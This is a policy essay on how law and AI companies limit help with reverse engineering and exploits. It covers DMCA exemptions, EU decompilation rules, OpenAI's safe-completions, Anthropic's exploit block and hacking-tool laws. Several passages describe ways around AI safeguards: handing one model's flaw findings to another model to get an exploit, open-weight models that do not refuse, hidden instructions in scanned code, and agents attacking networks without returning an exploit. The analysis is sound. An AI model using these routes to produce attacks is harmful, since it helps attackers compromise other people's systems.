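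Connectix copied the BIOS from a chip in the PlayStation console and ran it on ordinary computers that simulated the rest of the console. Its engineers watched the signals passing between the BIOS and the simulated hardware. Where this failed, they decompiled small parts of the BIOS.

Sony argued that much of the copying was unnecessary because Connectix could have decompiled the whole BIOS at the start and written its own version, instead of loading Sony's every time an engineer switched on a computer. Canby replied that the engineers could have made far fewer copies just by leaving their computers on. He said a rule that counted copies "could be easily manipulated" and would often push engineers toward the less efficient of two methods. Weisbach made a similar complaint about the old tests for taxing corporations.

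The trial court had drawn a different line, allowing engineers to study Sony's code but not to use it to develop a product. The appeals court rejected this distinction as artificial because reverse engineers go back and forth between the two. Rules based on purpose can run into this problem because two purposes that sound distinct in a legal argument can be impossible to separate in an engineer's daily work.

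### Compatibility in American and European law

Section 1201 of the DMCA, the 1998 law under which the studios sued Corley, prohibits breaking a digital lock to reach a program's code, even if copying the code would be fair use. Congress wanted to preserve the result in *Sega*, so it included section 1201(f), which exempts people who reverse engineer a program to make another program work with it.

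The European Union had already legislated on decompilation in its 1991 Software Directive, which it reissued in 2009. The directive has separate provisions for watching a program run and for decompiling it.

| Provision | What it allows | Purpose required | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1201(f) | Breaking a lock to analyze part of a program | Only to make an independently created program work with others | A right to use the copy, information not already readily available, and no copyright infringement |
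| EU Article 5(3) | Observing, studying or testing how a program functions | To find the ideas and principles behind it | A right to use the copy, and only while loading, running, displaying, transmitting or storing it as that right permits |
| EU Article 6 | Decompiling a program | Only to make an independently created program work with others | A right to use the copy, no other ready source for the information, and only the parts that are needed |

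Article 5(3) is close to an operation rule. Its stated purpose is so broad that it excludes few people, and even a direct competitor can rely on the article. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to World Programming, which had bought licenses for the SAS statistics program, studied how the program ran and written its own program that did the same things. World Programming had not seen the source code or decompiled the binary.

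Article 6 is a strict purpose rule that allows decompilation only for compatibility. The router's owner could probably rely on Article 5(3) to type overlong passwords into the login page and see whether it crashes. But Article 6 would not let the owner decompile the firmware to find the missing length check, even though both methods could find the same flaw.

Article 6 also bars people from passing on what they learn, except where compatibility requires it. If a programmer decompiles a printer driver to write a compatible one and notices a dangerous flaw, the article, read literally, doesn't allow the programmer to tell anyone about it. Section 1201(f) has a similar limit on sharing. Legislators wrote these conditions to stop people from publishing a competitor's secrets, and don't seem to have had security in mind.

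A good purpose does not always protect reverse engineers, either. Volunteers reverse engineered Battle.net, Blizzard's online gaming service, and wrote bnetd, a free server that did the same job but could not check, as Battle.net did, that each player had a genuine copy of the game. In *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005), the Eighth Circuit held that section 1201(f) did not protect the volunteers, because people could play pirated games on their server. It also enforced the license terms in which they had agreed not to reverse engineer the software. The EU directive makes such terms void where they conflict with Article 5(3) or Article 6, so an American company can forbid by contract much of what a European company must allow.

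### Correcting errors after *Top System*

Until 2021 it was unclear whether Article 6 was the only legal basis for decompiling software in Europe. The question arose in a dispute over software used by Selor, the office that recruited staff for the Belgian government. Top System, a software company, had written several applications for Selor using parts of its own general-purpose framework. When the applications malfunctioned, Selor decompiled some of the framework to switch off a faulty function. Top System sued in 2009.

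Selor was not trying to make a new program compatible, so it could not rely on Article 6. But Article 5(1) lets a lawful buyer copy and alter a program when necessary to use it as intended, "including for error correction". The provision doesn't mention decompilation.

In October 2021, the Court of Justice ruled that a buyer may decompile a program to correct errors. It reasoned that decompiling consists of copying and altering code, which Article 5(1) permits. A buyer who has only a binary usually cannot correct errors any other way, so requiring that the decompilation also be for compatibility would make the right almost useless. The buyer may decompile only as far as the correction requires and may not use the result for anything else. A contract can regulate how errors get fixed, for example by giving the supplier the job, but it cannot prohibit correction altogether.

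This would help the factory that has lost the source code for its control program more than it would help a security researcher. The court described an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction, but a router that doesn't limit password length works correctly for everyone who types a short password. A court might well treat the missing check as an error anyway, but the ruling concerned an owner who already knew that something was wrong. It is harder to argue that decompiling is necessary to correct an error when nobody yet knows whether there is one.

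### What is a class of works?

Congress expected the ban on breaking locks to sometimes prevent lawful uses that its exemptions didn't cover, so it set up a review every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who directs the US Copyright Office, recommends temporary exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts them. The statute requires each exemption to cover a "particular class of copyrighted works" but doesn't define "class".

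According to congressional reports, the drafters started from the broad categories in copyright law, such as literary works, and expected the Register to narrow them into classes. Scientific journals and computer operating systems are both legally literary works, but they are too different to share a class. Westerns or comedies would be too narrow as classes of film. These examples all classify by the kind of work rather than by the user.

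In the first review, in 2000, libraries and universities proposed classes such as "fair use works", which would have depended on how people used the works. Marybeth Peters, then the Register, rejected them. The statute refers to a "class of works", and Peters read this as requiring a class based on "attributes of the works themselves", not on outside facts such as the intended use or the users.

Only two classes passed in 2000: the lists of websites that filtering software blocks, and literary works, including programs, behind locks that no longer worked properly. In 2003, Peters recommended exempting programs and video games distributed in obsolete formats. These exemptions come very close to format rules, because anyone could use them for any lawful reason as long as the work behind the lock was of the right kind.

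The problem with this approach became clear in the 2006 review, when film professors at the University of Pennsylvania asked to copy clips from DVDs to show one after another in class. Videotapes had no lock, but their picture was too poor for teaching color and composition. Under the 2000 reading, Peters could exempt films on DVD either for everybody or for nobody. She would have had to remove a protection that the studios relied on, just to help a few classrooms, or stop a plainly lawful use.

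Under Peters's new interpretation, a class still had to start from a type of work, but the Register could refine it by user or use. An exemption could then remedy proven harm without extending to people who had proved none. The new class covered audiovisual works in the library of a college's film or media studies department, when professors of those subjects copied parts of them for teaching.

This reversal is the most direct evidence in copyright law about rules based on artifact type. The same official, applying the same statute, tried such a rule for six years and gave it up because it could only allow too much or nothing. Anthropic faces a similar choice with binaries. The Copyright Office could avoid this choice by naming professors in the regulation, because nobody had to check a professor's credentials before the DVD played. A court could check them later if a studio sued.

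Exemption classes now routinely specify the user and the use as well as the type of work. The current regulation applies to "persons who engage in certain noninfringing uses of specified classes" of works (U.S. Copyright Office (2024)). The Office also asks for "the types of users who want access" on its form for proposing new exemptions. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists one exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit universities analyze large collections of films, and another that lets people with a smart television install other software on it. The television exemption may cover some of the owners whom AI safeguards blocked in 2026.

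The better fit takes more work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) ran to more than 200 pages and recommended over two dozen exemptions, compared with the two that passed in 2000. Weinberg calculates in *Unbalanced Interests* that public interest groups spent thousands of hours on the 2024 review, much of it requesting permission for things that were already legal apart from breaking the digital lock. The exemptions also expire after three years unless somebody requests them again.

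### Security research, from music CDs to any program

The DMCA has a permanent exemption for security testing, in section 1201(j), but it requires authorization from the owner or operator of the computer, and it is unclear whether it covers several kinds of research. Researchers therefore sought exemptions through the three-year reviews. Their first success came in 2006, after Sony BMG sold music CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on customers' computers. The software hid itself and opened security holes that attackers could use.

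| Review | What researchers could unlock | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Music CDs whose copy protection created security flaws | Good-faith testing, investigation or correction of the flaws |
| 2010 | Video games for personal computers | Findings used primarily to promote security |
| 2012 | Nothing | The exemption lapsed |
| 2015 | Programs in consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and some medical devices | A lawfully acquired device, a controlled environment and no breach of any other law |
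| 2018 | Any computer program | A lawfully acquired device, or permission from the owner or operator of the system |
| 2021 | Any computer program | Breaking another law no longer removes the exemption, but can still be punished separately |
| 2024 | Any computer program | Renewed |

The 2015 and 2018 exemptions covered far more than the earlier ones, which named particular products because researchers had shown a problem with those products. But the next dangerous flaw was likely to be in something else, and the 2015 list still left out industrial equipment. By 2018 the Copyright Office had dropped its limits on the type of artifact and relied on the purpose of the research, backed by conditions on how researchers work.

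Under the current wording, the researcher must act in good faith and solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to anyone. The findings must serve primarily to make the devices or their users safer, and the researcher must not use or keep them in a way that helps people infringe copyright.

The router's owner and a hired tester both meet these conditions by testing the firmware at home and reporting the flaw to the manufacturer. The thief who bought the same router also acquired it lawfully and may test it just as carefully, but doesn't qualify because of the purpose of the testing and what happens to the findings. American copyright law therefore separates the four people who want the router's flaws the same way the ideal purpose rule did, whether they work from source code or a binary. However, the exemption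 only protects researchers from a particular kind of lawsuit and doesn't oblige an AI company to help them.

### The refusal for AI research

In the 2024 review, researchers asked for a new exemption to test AI systems for bias and other faults. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that supporters wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" as well as security and safety. IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* quotes the council as arguing that the proposal defined its class the same way existing exemptions did, by a type of work (computer programs) and a set of users (people doing good-faith research).

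IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the U.S. Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, found that the obstacles to this research came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms. For example, an exemption from section 1201 would not restore a researcher's account if a company suspended it. The Office stressed that it was not judging the value of the research and that petitioners could return with more evidence.

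The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's view that some common ways of testing AI models don't violate the DMCA. But it warned that breaking encryption for AI research is probably still illegal if the purpose isn't security. So a researcher who unlocks a program to learn whether an attacker could take it over may have an exemption, while a colleague who unlocks the same program in the same way to learn whether it discriminates against women may not. Purpose rules, like format rules, evidently draw lines between nearly identical things.

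The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office announced on October 28, 2026 that the Register intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and will need new evidence, so the exemption for security research should survive. The Office sorted the new proposals and the contested renewal into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and final replies are due on March 22.

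### Purpose in a courtroom and in a classifier

The Ninth Circuit judged Accolade's purpose after the company had finished its work. The judges had the manual, the finished games, a byte count of the shared code, and statements from the employees and an expert. A classifier that receives a request to decompile a game cartridge has none of this, because most of it doesn't exist yet. An engineer who makes that request could go on to write a compatible game or to sell copies of Sega's games.

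A classifier could check little of what the security exemption requires. It can't tell whether the user bought the device or what the user will do with the findings later. An AI agent might be able to see whether it is working on a local file or on somebody's live network, which is some evidence about the environment, but it would have to rely on the user's word that they are acting in good faith.

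Courts have difficulty judging purpose even with good evidence. The trial judges in *Sega* and *Connectix* both ruled against the reverse engineer, and the Ninth Circuit reversed both rulings. In *Sega*, the two courts disagreed about whether Accolade had any alternative to decompiling and whether it had cost Sega sales. A court order barred Accolade from selling its games from April 3 to August 28, 1992, for conduct that the Ninth Circuit then found to be fair use. A wrongful block by a classifier usually does much less harm, particularly if an older model answers instead.

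Judging people after the fact suits copyright law better than it would suit an AI company, which could answer requests and later close the accounts of users who turn out to have lied. A copyright infringer normally has to sell or distribute something, which brings the infringement to the owner's attention, and money can repair most of the damage. Someone who breaks into home networks has no reason to publicize it, and may need only one good answer from the model before abandoning the account.

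The harms also differ in kind. Copyright law protects owners from people who take their work without paying, so judges ask whether the copying replaces sales. A burglar who finds a flaw in a router's firmware doesn't reduce the manufacturer's sales, so he would do better than Accolade on the fair-use factor about the market. The requirement of a "legitimate reason" could exclude the burglar, but judges developed it in disputes between competitors. Conversely, bnetd's volunteers lost because their server admitted pirated games, although this endangered nobody's security.

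In 2015 the Copyright Office delayed most of the security-research exemption for a year so that the agencies responsible for cars and medical devices could prepare, but it let research on voting machines begin at once. By its own terms, the exemption is no defense under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Congress left it to those laws to prevent attacks, so the success of purpose rules in copyright is limited evidence that such rules would stop attackers.

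The DMCA's three-year exemptions protect a person who breaks a digital lock for a permitted purpose, but not somebody who supplies other people with the tool for breaking it. A supplier's liability depends on what the tool's makers mainly designed it for, whether it has other significant commercial uses, and how they market it. A customer's good intentions do not excuse the supplier. A court can question a professor or a researcher about one particular act, but a supplier deals with thousands of strangers and seldom knows what any of them will do, and an AI company is in much the same position.

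## Limits on what a model may return

A company that cannot tell what its users will do with an answer can still limit what the answer contains. It could let a model examine any file, whether source code or binary, and restrict only what the model returns. A company that blocks binaries uses the file to guess who is asking, whereas one with an output rule gives everyone the same answer and tries to ensure that even the worst user could do little harm with it.

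### From an explanation to an exploit

BlueKeep was a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature that lets people use a computer from another device. Until Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2019, an attacker could use it to run code on the computer over a network. The table lists five things a model might have returned to someone asking about BlueKeep at the time, ordered by how much work each leaves for an attacker.

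| Output | What it provides | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | Why attackers target remote-access software | Find a flaw |
| Location of the flaw | The part of Remote Desktop that contains the mistake | Work out what the mistake is, how to trigger it and what it allows |
| Patch | Corrected code, which also shows what was wrong | Work out how to trigger the mistake and what it allows |
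| Crashing input | Data that makes an unpatched computer fail | Turn the crash into control of the computer |
| Working exploit | Code that takes control of an unpatched computer | Find unpatched computers and run it |

Defenders would rank these outputs differently. The patch is most useful to whoever maintains the software, and it tells an attacker only a little more than the flaw's location does. The exploit does nothing to fix the flaw. An output rule uses this difference. The router's owner and manufacturer mainly want to find and fix the flaws, so they lose little if the model won't write exploits, while the thief loses help with the part that takes the most skill. The hired tester loses more than the owner does, because clients often want proof that somebody could break in.

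### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts requesting the same electrical specifications for igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

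Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead. It has two stages. The model first learns from examples written with the relevant safety policy at hand. Each example gives a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. The model then practices on its own, and a separate reward model scores each answer for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

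reward = *h* × *s*

An answer can score high on helpfulness without doing what the user asked, for example by offering a good alternative. The table shows invented scores for four answers to a request for a BlueKeep exploit.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An explanation of the risk and how to install the patch | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
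| The same explanation with some technical detail that the policy restricts | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If OpenAI added the scores, the exploit would get 1.0, nearly as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. Multiplying them gives the exploit a reward of zero, however helpful it is. But the formula still lets a model trade a small violation for more helpfulness. If the reward model scored the last answer slightly higher for safety, at 0.8, that answer's reward would rise to 0.72, and training would favor it over the fully safe explanation.

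OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior, and the test is now whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For instance, a question about how car thieves work should get a broad overview of well-known methods. The user's purpose can still narrow what is allowed, but not widen it. The model should refuse someone who announces a plan to hurt people, even if the information is otherwise allowed.

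Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and used an AI model to grade the answers. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so they also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. The safe-completion model was again safer on dual-use prompts, and about as safe as the other model on malicious ones. People then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

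| Models compared | Answers rated safe: refusal training | Answers rated safe: safe-completion | Judged more helpful: refusal training | Judged more helpful: safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety did. The unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An output rule should mainly limit the damage when the model misjudges a request.

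The results don't separate cybersecurity from other domains. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that labeling a user's intent can be subjective. Their example is the request "exploit this buffer overflow", which could come from a student or an attacker. They graded answers one at a time, so the study can't show whether a user could assemble an exploit from several individually safe answers.

### The Model Spec on detail and transformation

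OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, turns this approach into written rules. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts but leave out detailed instructions, calculations and strategic advice that could increase the risk. Users don't get more detail by giving a good reason, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing one. The same limits apply to forbidden content that is enciphered, written backwards or translated, so a dangerous program and a poem with the same instructions would be treated alike.

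The document lets the model translate, summarize, classify or reformat text that the user supplies, even if the model would not be allowed to write that text itself. The model may not add forbidden material, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for doing harm. An analyst could therefore have a criminal's notes translated into English, but the model should not repair a broken exploit that a user pastes in. The exception covers only information, so it does not let the model carry out a forbidden action that is labeled a translation.

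OpenAI reasons that users who already have the text gain little from a new version of it, especially when ordinary software could do the conversion. Anthropic blocks searching binaries on the opposite assumption, that converting a binary to source code is hard enough to stop people. Both can be right, because translating a page is much easier than decompiling a large program. But the argument for OpenAI's exception weakens as the conversion gets harder. A model that turns a vague description of an attack into a program supplies skill that the description didn't contain, which is why the ban on filling in missing parts is so important.

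These rules stayed in place after GPT-5. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that safe completion became the document's standard style of refusal in September 2025, and they list no change to the rules on detail or transformation in the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions. GPT-6 Astra's launch policy follows the same pattern, allowing secure code review but not demonstration exploits. Some researchers still want a firm boundary between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps that boundary but steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

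### Finding and fixing without exploiting

Anthropic's rule is simpler. It blocks a model from writing exploits, even where the model may find and fix the flaw. Anthropic admits that attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or patches, and says this is why it blocks automatic exploit generation. It doesn't want to block the reports and patches, because it shares the security community's long-standing view that they help defenders more than attackers.

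In August 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Mythos 5, a model it had restricted to a few organizations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) states that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. The company therefore planned to give more people the model's results without giving them direct access to it.

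The first such product was Claude Security, for customers on the Enterprise plan. A customer selects a code repository, and Mythos 5 scans it and returns each flaw with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. A customer who wants to work on a patch interactively must use the models it already has. Security companies are building Mythos 5 into their own tools in a similar way, so a customer might see only a list of patches or an alert.

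This is a stricter limit than a classifier can provide. A classifier has to recognize a request for an exploit however the user words it, but users of these products have nowhere to type one. They still choose the code, which could contain hidden instructions to the model. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task.

The findings are harder to control. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic checks this. An attacker might scan a public library, then give the list of flaws to another company's model and ask for an exploit.

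### Does published exploit code lead to attacks?

If exploits are more dangerous than written warnings, attackers should use a flaw more often when exploit code for it is public. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, which describes the first version of a system that estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw. They collected 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018 and checked for recorded attacks within a year of publication.

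| Vulnerabilities | Number | Share with a recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With published exploit code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With "weaponized" code | 283 | 37.1% |

Weaponized code is an exploit built into a ready-made toolkit such as Metasploit, which professional testers also use. From these figures, the rate for flaws without published code comes to about 2.4%, roughly a seventh of the rate for flaws with it.

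Some of that difference comes from the flaws themselves. Jacobs and colleagues used logistic regression to account for the software's maker, the type of flaw and the number of web pages its official entry cites. With these held constant, the odds of an attack were still 4.5 times as high when exploit code was public, and 7.4 times as high when it was weaponized. BlueKeep had both kinds of code, and its modeled chance of attack within a year was 95%. Their formula gives 73% without the weaponized code and 37% without either kind. Even if nobody had published an exploit, BlueKeep would therefore have been about ten times as likely to be attacked as the average flaw.

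The remaining association could have other causes. Researchers and attackers are both drawn to flaws that are easy to exploit in popular products, and the 16 variables capture this only roughly. Researchers may also publish code because attacks have already begun. The study recorded whether code existed, but not whether it appeared before the attacks.

Detection can also distort the figures, because attacks on flaws without public code may be easier to miss. The recorded attacks came from systems that recognize known attack patterns, and public code makes those patterns easier to describe. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 37 flaws for which defenders had published detection rules. For 33 of them, Python exploit code was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days.

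Exploit code and written advisories are also hard to compare because they often appear almost together. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Householder and colleagues in which 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities had public exploit code, which appeared after a median delay of two days. An advisory alone can also cause harm. The same paper cites Bilge and Dumitras, who studied 18 flaws that attackers had been using secretly and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure.

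Later versions of EPSS still use public exploit code as an input. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the system now predicts attacks over the next 30 days and updates its scores daily. But public exploit code could predict attacks without causing them, so its use in EPSS doesn't establish how many attacks would disappear if nobody published exploits.

A recent natural experiment tests whether more reports and patches lead to more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The number of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not change relative to 26 other large firms outside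 China. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% by about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

Mosk treats the fall as suggestive because the study includes only 13 firms with access, which can make the estimates look more precise than they are. The firms were also reporting flaws in products they could fix, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a stranger gets the list of flaws first. It does support Anthropic's view that finding and fixing flaws needn't help attackers much.

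Mosk describes public exploit code and real attacks as "only loosely linked", and the older data support this. In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, more than four fifths of the flaws with published code had no recorded attack, and about 60% of the flaws with a recorded attack had no published code. Exploit code therefore appears to carry more risk than other kinds of output, but nobody has measured how much of the difference is due to the code.

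The studies may even understate the danger of exploits that a model writes. Defenders can prepare for a published exploit, but one written in a private conversation helps only the person who asked for it.

### What a patch gives away

Open-source patches are often public before the official warning, which gives attackers an early chance at patch diffing. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating exploits from patches, examined 26,803 vulnerabilities with fixes on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, developers committed the fix before the vulnerability's official entry appeared, with a median gap of 18 days.

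Installing the patch takes longer still. Jacobs and colleagues cite data from almost 300 companies, which took a median of 100 days to deal with a vulnerability after discovering it. An attacker who can work out an exploit from a patch may therefore have months to use that exploit.

Blocking patches would be a poor response because it would leave the flaw open to everyone who finds it independently. But a patch also reveals the flaw, so it is safest with someone who can release it. If Opus 5 writes a patch for a project's maintainers, they can choose when to publish it, but a stranger given the same patch learns about a flaw that the maintainers may not know they have.

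### Exploits that defenders need

Defenders sometimes need a working exploit to show that a flaw matters. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but the flaw may be only a nuisance, and software companies have to decide what to fix first. Mosk reports that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, while their disclosures rose by only about 470 a month. The gap suggests that many flaws are waiting to be checked and fixed, and exploits can help prioritize them. Exploits can also help detect attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* describes a system that turns public exploit code into rules for finding signs of an attack in a company's logs.

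OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by making exceptions for approved users. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating vulnerabilities, reproducing them in an authorized test environment and verifying fixes. Users need access through Daybreak, the company's program for defenders. The block on exploits still applies to everyone else, so they have to rely on weaker proof.

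### From a flaw to an exploit

The block on exploits is most useful when turning a flaw into an exploit is difficult. In Opus 5's launch tests, the model caused a crash on nearly four fifths of the targets in the search through open-source projects. Anthropic graded the control each attack achieved on five levels, and Opus 5 reached the top two on only 10 of about 830 targets. It could find far more flaws in well-maintained software than it could exploit, so the block withheld little from users who started with nothing.

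The gap was much smaller in Anthropic's Firefox test, where each model started with crashes that an earlier model had found. The models tried to turn these crashes into exploits in a copy of the JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defenses. Gaining control of a processor register counted as partial success.

| Model | Trials with at least partial success, out of 250 | Complete exploits | Complete exploits as a share of those trials |
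|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at getting partway to an exploit, but much worse at completing one. In ExploitBench, Anthropic gives the model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it, then asks for an exploit. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. A patch that was nearly useless to an attacker relying on Opus 4.8 could be enough for one using Opus 5 without its safeguards.

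These results show how an output rule can become ineffective without anyone changing it. A user can ask one model to locate a flaw, then give the answer to another that will write the exploit. The rule works only as long as the models that can write the exploit refuse to, and an open-weight model may not refuse.

A company could respond by restricting the earlier outputs too, first crashing inputs, then patches and bug locations. That would take away the outputs defenders value most. OpenAI's policy can adjust more gradually because it considers how far an answer lowers the barrier to harm, which depends on what other tools can do with it. But the model then has to assess those tools' abilities correctly, and users will find the limits harder to predict than a ban on exploits.

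An AI agent may be able to attack a network without returning an exploit. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on a simulated company network with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Anthropic reports that the model completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5, although nobody was defending the network. An agent can do this and return only a two-line message that the task is complete, so an output rule has to cover the commands it runs as well as its final answer.

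## Judging users by purpose or identity

Output limits apply to all users equally, so a company that wants to give a working exploit to a hired tester but not to a thief has to tell the two apart. Legislators faced this problem when they outlawed hacking tools, because security professionals use many of the same tools as criminals. The laws they wrote depended on the user's purpose, and security workers objected that nobody could predict how a court would judge that purpose.

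### Criminal laws on hacking tools

Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, requires member countries to outlaw producing, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" to break into computers, intercept data, or interfere with data or systems. According to the official commentary by the Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but rejected this because prosecutors could rarely have proved it. They also rejected covering every tool, because the defendant's intent would then have been the only test. They settled on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools.

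Even when a tool meets this description, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant specifically intended somebody to commit one of these offenses with it. The article doesn't apply to tools made for authorized testing or for protecting a computer.

British law tests a person's intent or belief, not the design of the tool. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers any "article", including any program or electronic data. It is an offense to make or supply one intending it for use in computer crime, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

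Security workers objected most to the word "likely". Suppose 100,000 people download a free program for testing passwords, and one in 10,000 uses it to commit a crime. The author can be almost certain that somebody will misuse the program, and almost as certain that any particular user won't. The section leaves unclear which belief counts. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use and whether its maker sells it through legitimate channels. These criteria protect an established commercial product better than a new tool from an unknown researcher.

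### Germany's "hacker paragraph"

Since August 2007, Section 202c of the German Criminal Code has punished anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose "purpose" is such an offense. Schuster (2008) found contradictory hints in the legislative record about what "purpose" meant. If it meant a program's objective purpose, the section would also cover tools that people use both legally and illegally.

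Stuckenberg warned about this in an expert statement to the German parliament while the section was still a bill. People can commit computer crimes with harmless everyday programs, so a program should not be illegal merely because it is suitable for crime. Stuckenberg contrasted the bill with the Budapest Convention, which limits the offense by both the tool's design and the person's intent.

In a slide presentation, Wegener (2008) repeatedly told system administrators not to panic. Wegener advised that they could keep using dual-use tools, but should clearly define the scope of every security audit and avoid advertising anything as a tool for breaking into systems. Wegener could not say whether it was safe to pass dual-use tools on to strangers, which is how most free security software reaches its users.

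In May 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) considered three complaints about § 202c. According to the lawyer Kerner, in *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB*, the court declined to take up the challenge but said that courts must interpret the section in line with the constitution. The decision, *Strafbarkeit des Vorbereitens des Ausspähens und Abfangens von Daten* (BVerfG, 2009), deals with both dual-use tools and security testing. Slides from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, quote the central passage, which says that a program falls under the section only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of using it for one of these offenses, and only if that intention shows outwardly. The program's design or its maker's advertising could show this intention.

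Most of the tools in the complaints did not qualify. Complainants who did handle real malware, for example to test a client's defenses, lacked the criminal intent. The ruling therefore protected ordinary security work but made a program's legal status depend on its history. If a researcher and a criminal independently wrote identical programs, only the criminal's would fall under the section.

| Provision | What the tool must be | What the prosecutor must prove about the person |
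|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intent that somebody use it for such a crime |
| UK section 3A | Any article | Intent or, for a supplier, belief that criminal use is likely |
| German section 202c, since 2009 | Developed or modified for computer crime, with outward signs of this | Intent to prepare such a crime |

Even after the ruling, a January 2013 text drafted for a commission of inquiry of the Bundestag (2013) still referred to uncertainty in security companies and universities. It recommended studying how the computer crime laws affected the search for vulnerabilities and, if necessary, making their wording more precise. A purpose rule can discourage legitimate work even if courts apply it sensibly, because researchers have to decide whether to publish a tool long before any court considers their purpose.

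### Export controls on intrusion software

Export officials first based their controls on the type of artifact and later added purpose and identity. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries then coordinated their export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the members wanted to control this trade.

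The text defines intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. A working exploit for the router could easily fit this definition. But the rules control only the systems and software that people use to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the console a police force uses to direct spyware on a suspect's phone. They don't control the intrusion software itself, so a traveler whose phone is infected doesn't export a controlled item by crossing a border.

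This format rule is less precise than it sounds, because the members also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software, meaning the technical information needed to write it. A researcher who finds a flaw and explains to a foreign manufacturer how an exploit for it works may be sending that information.

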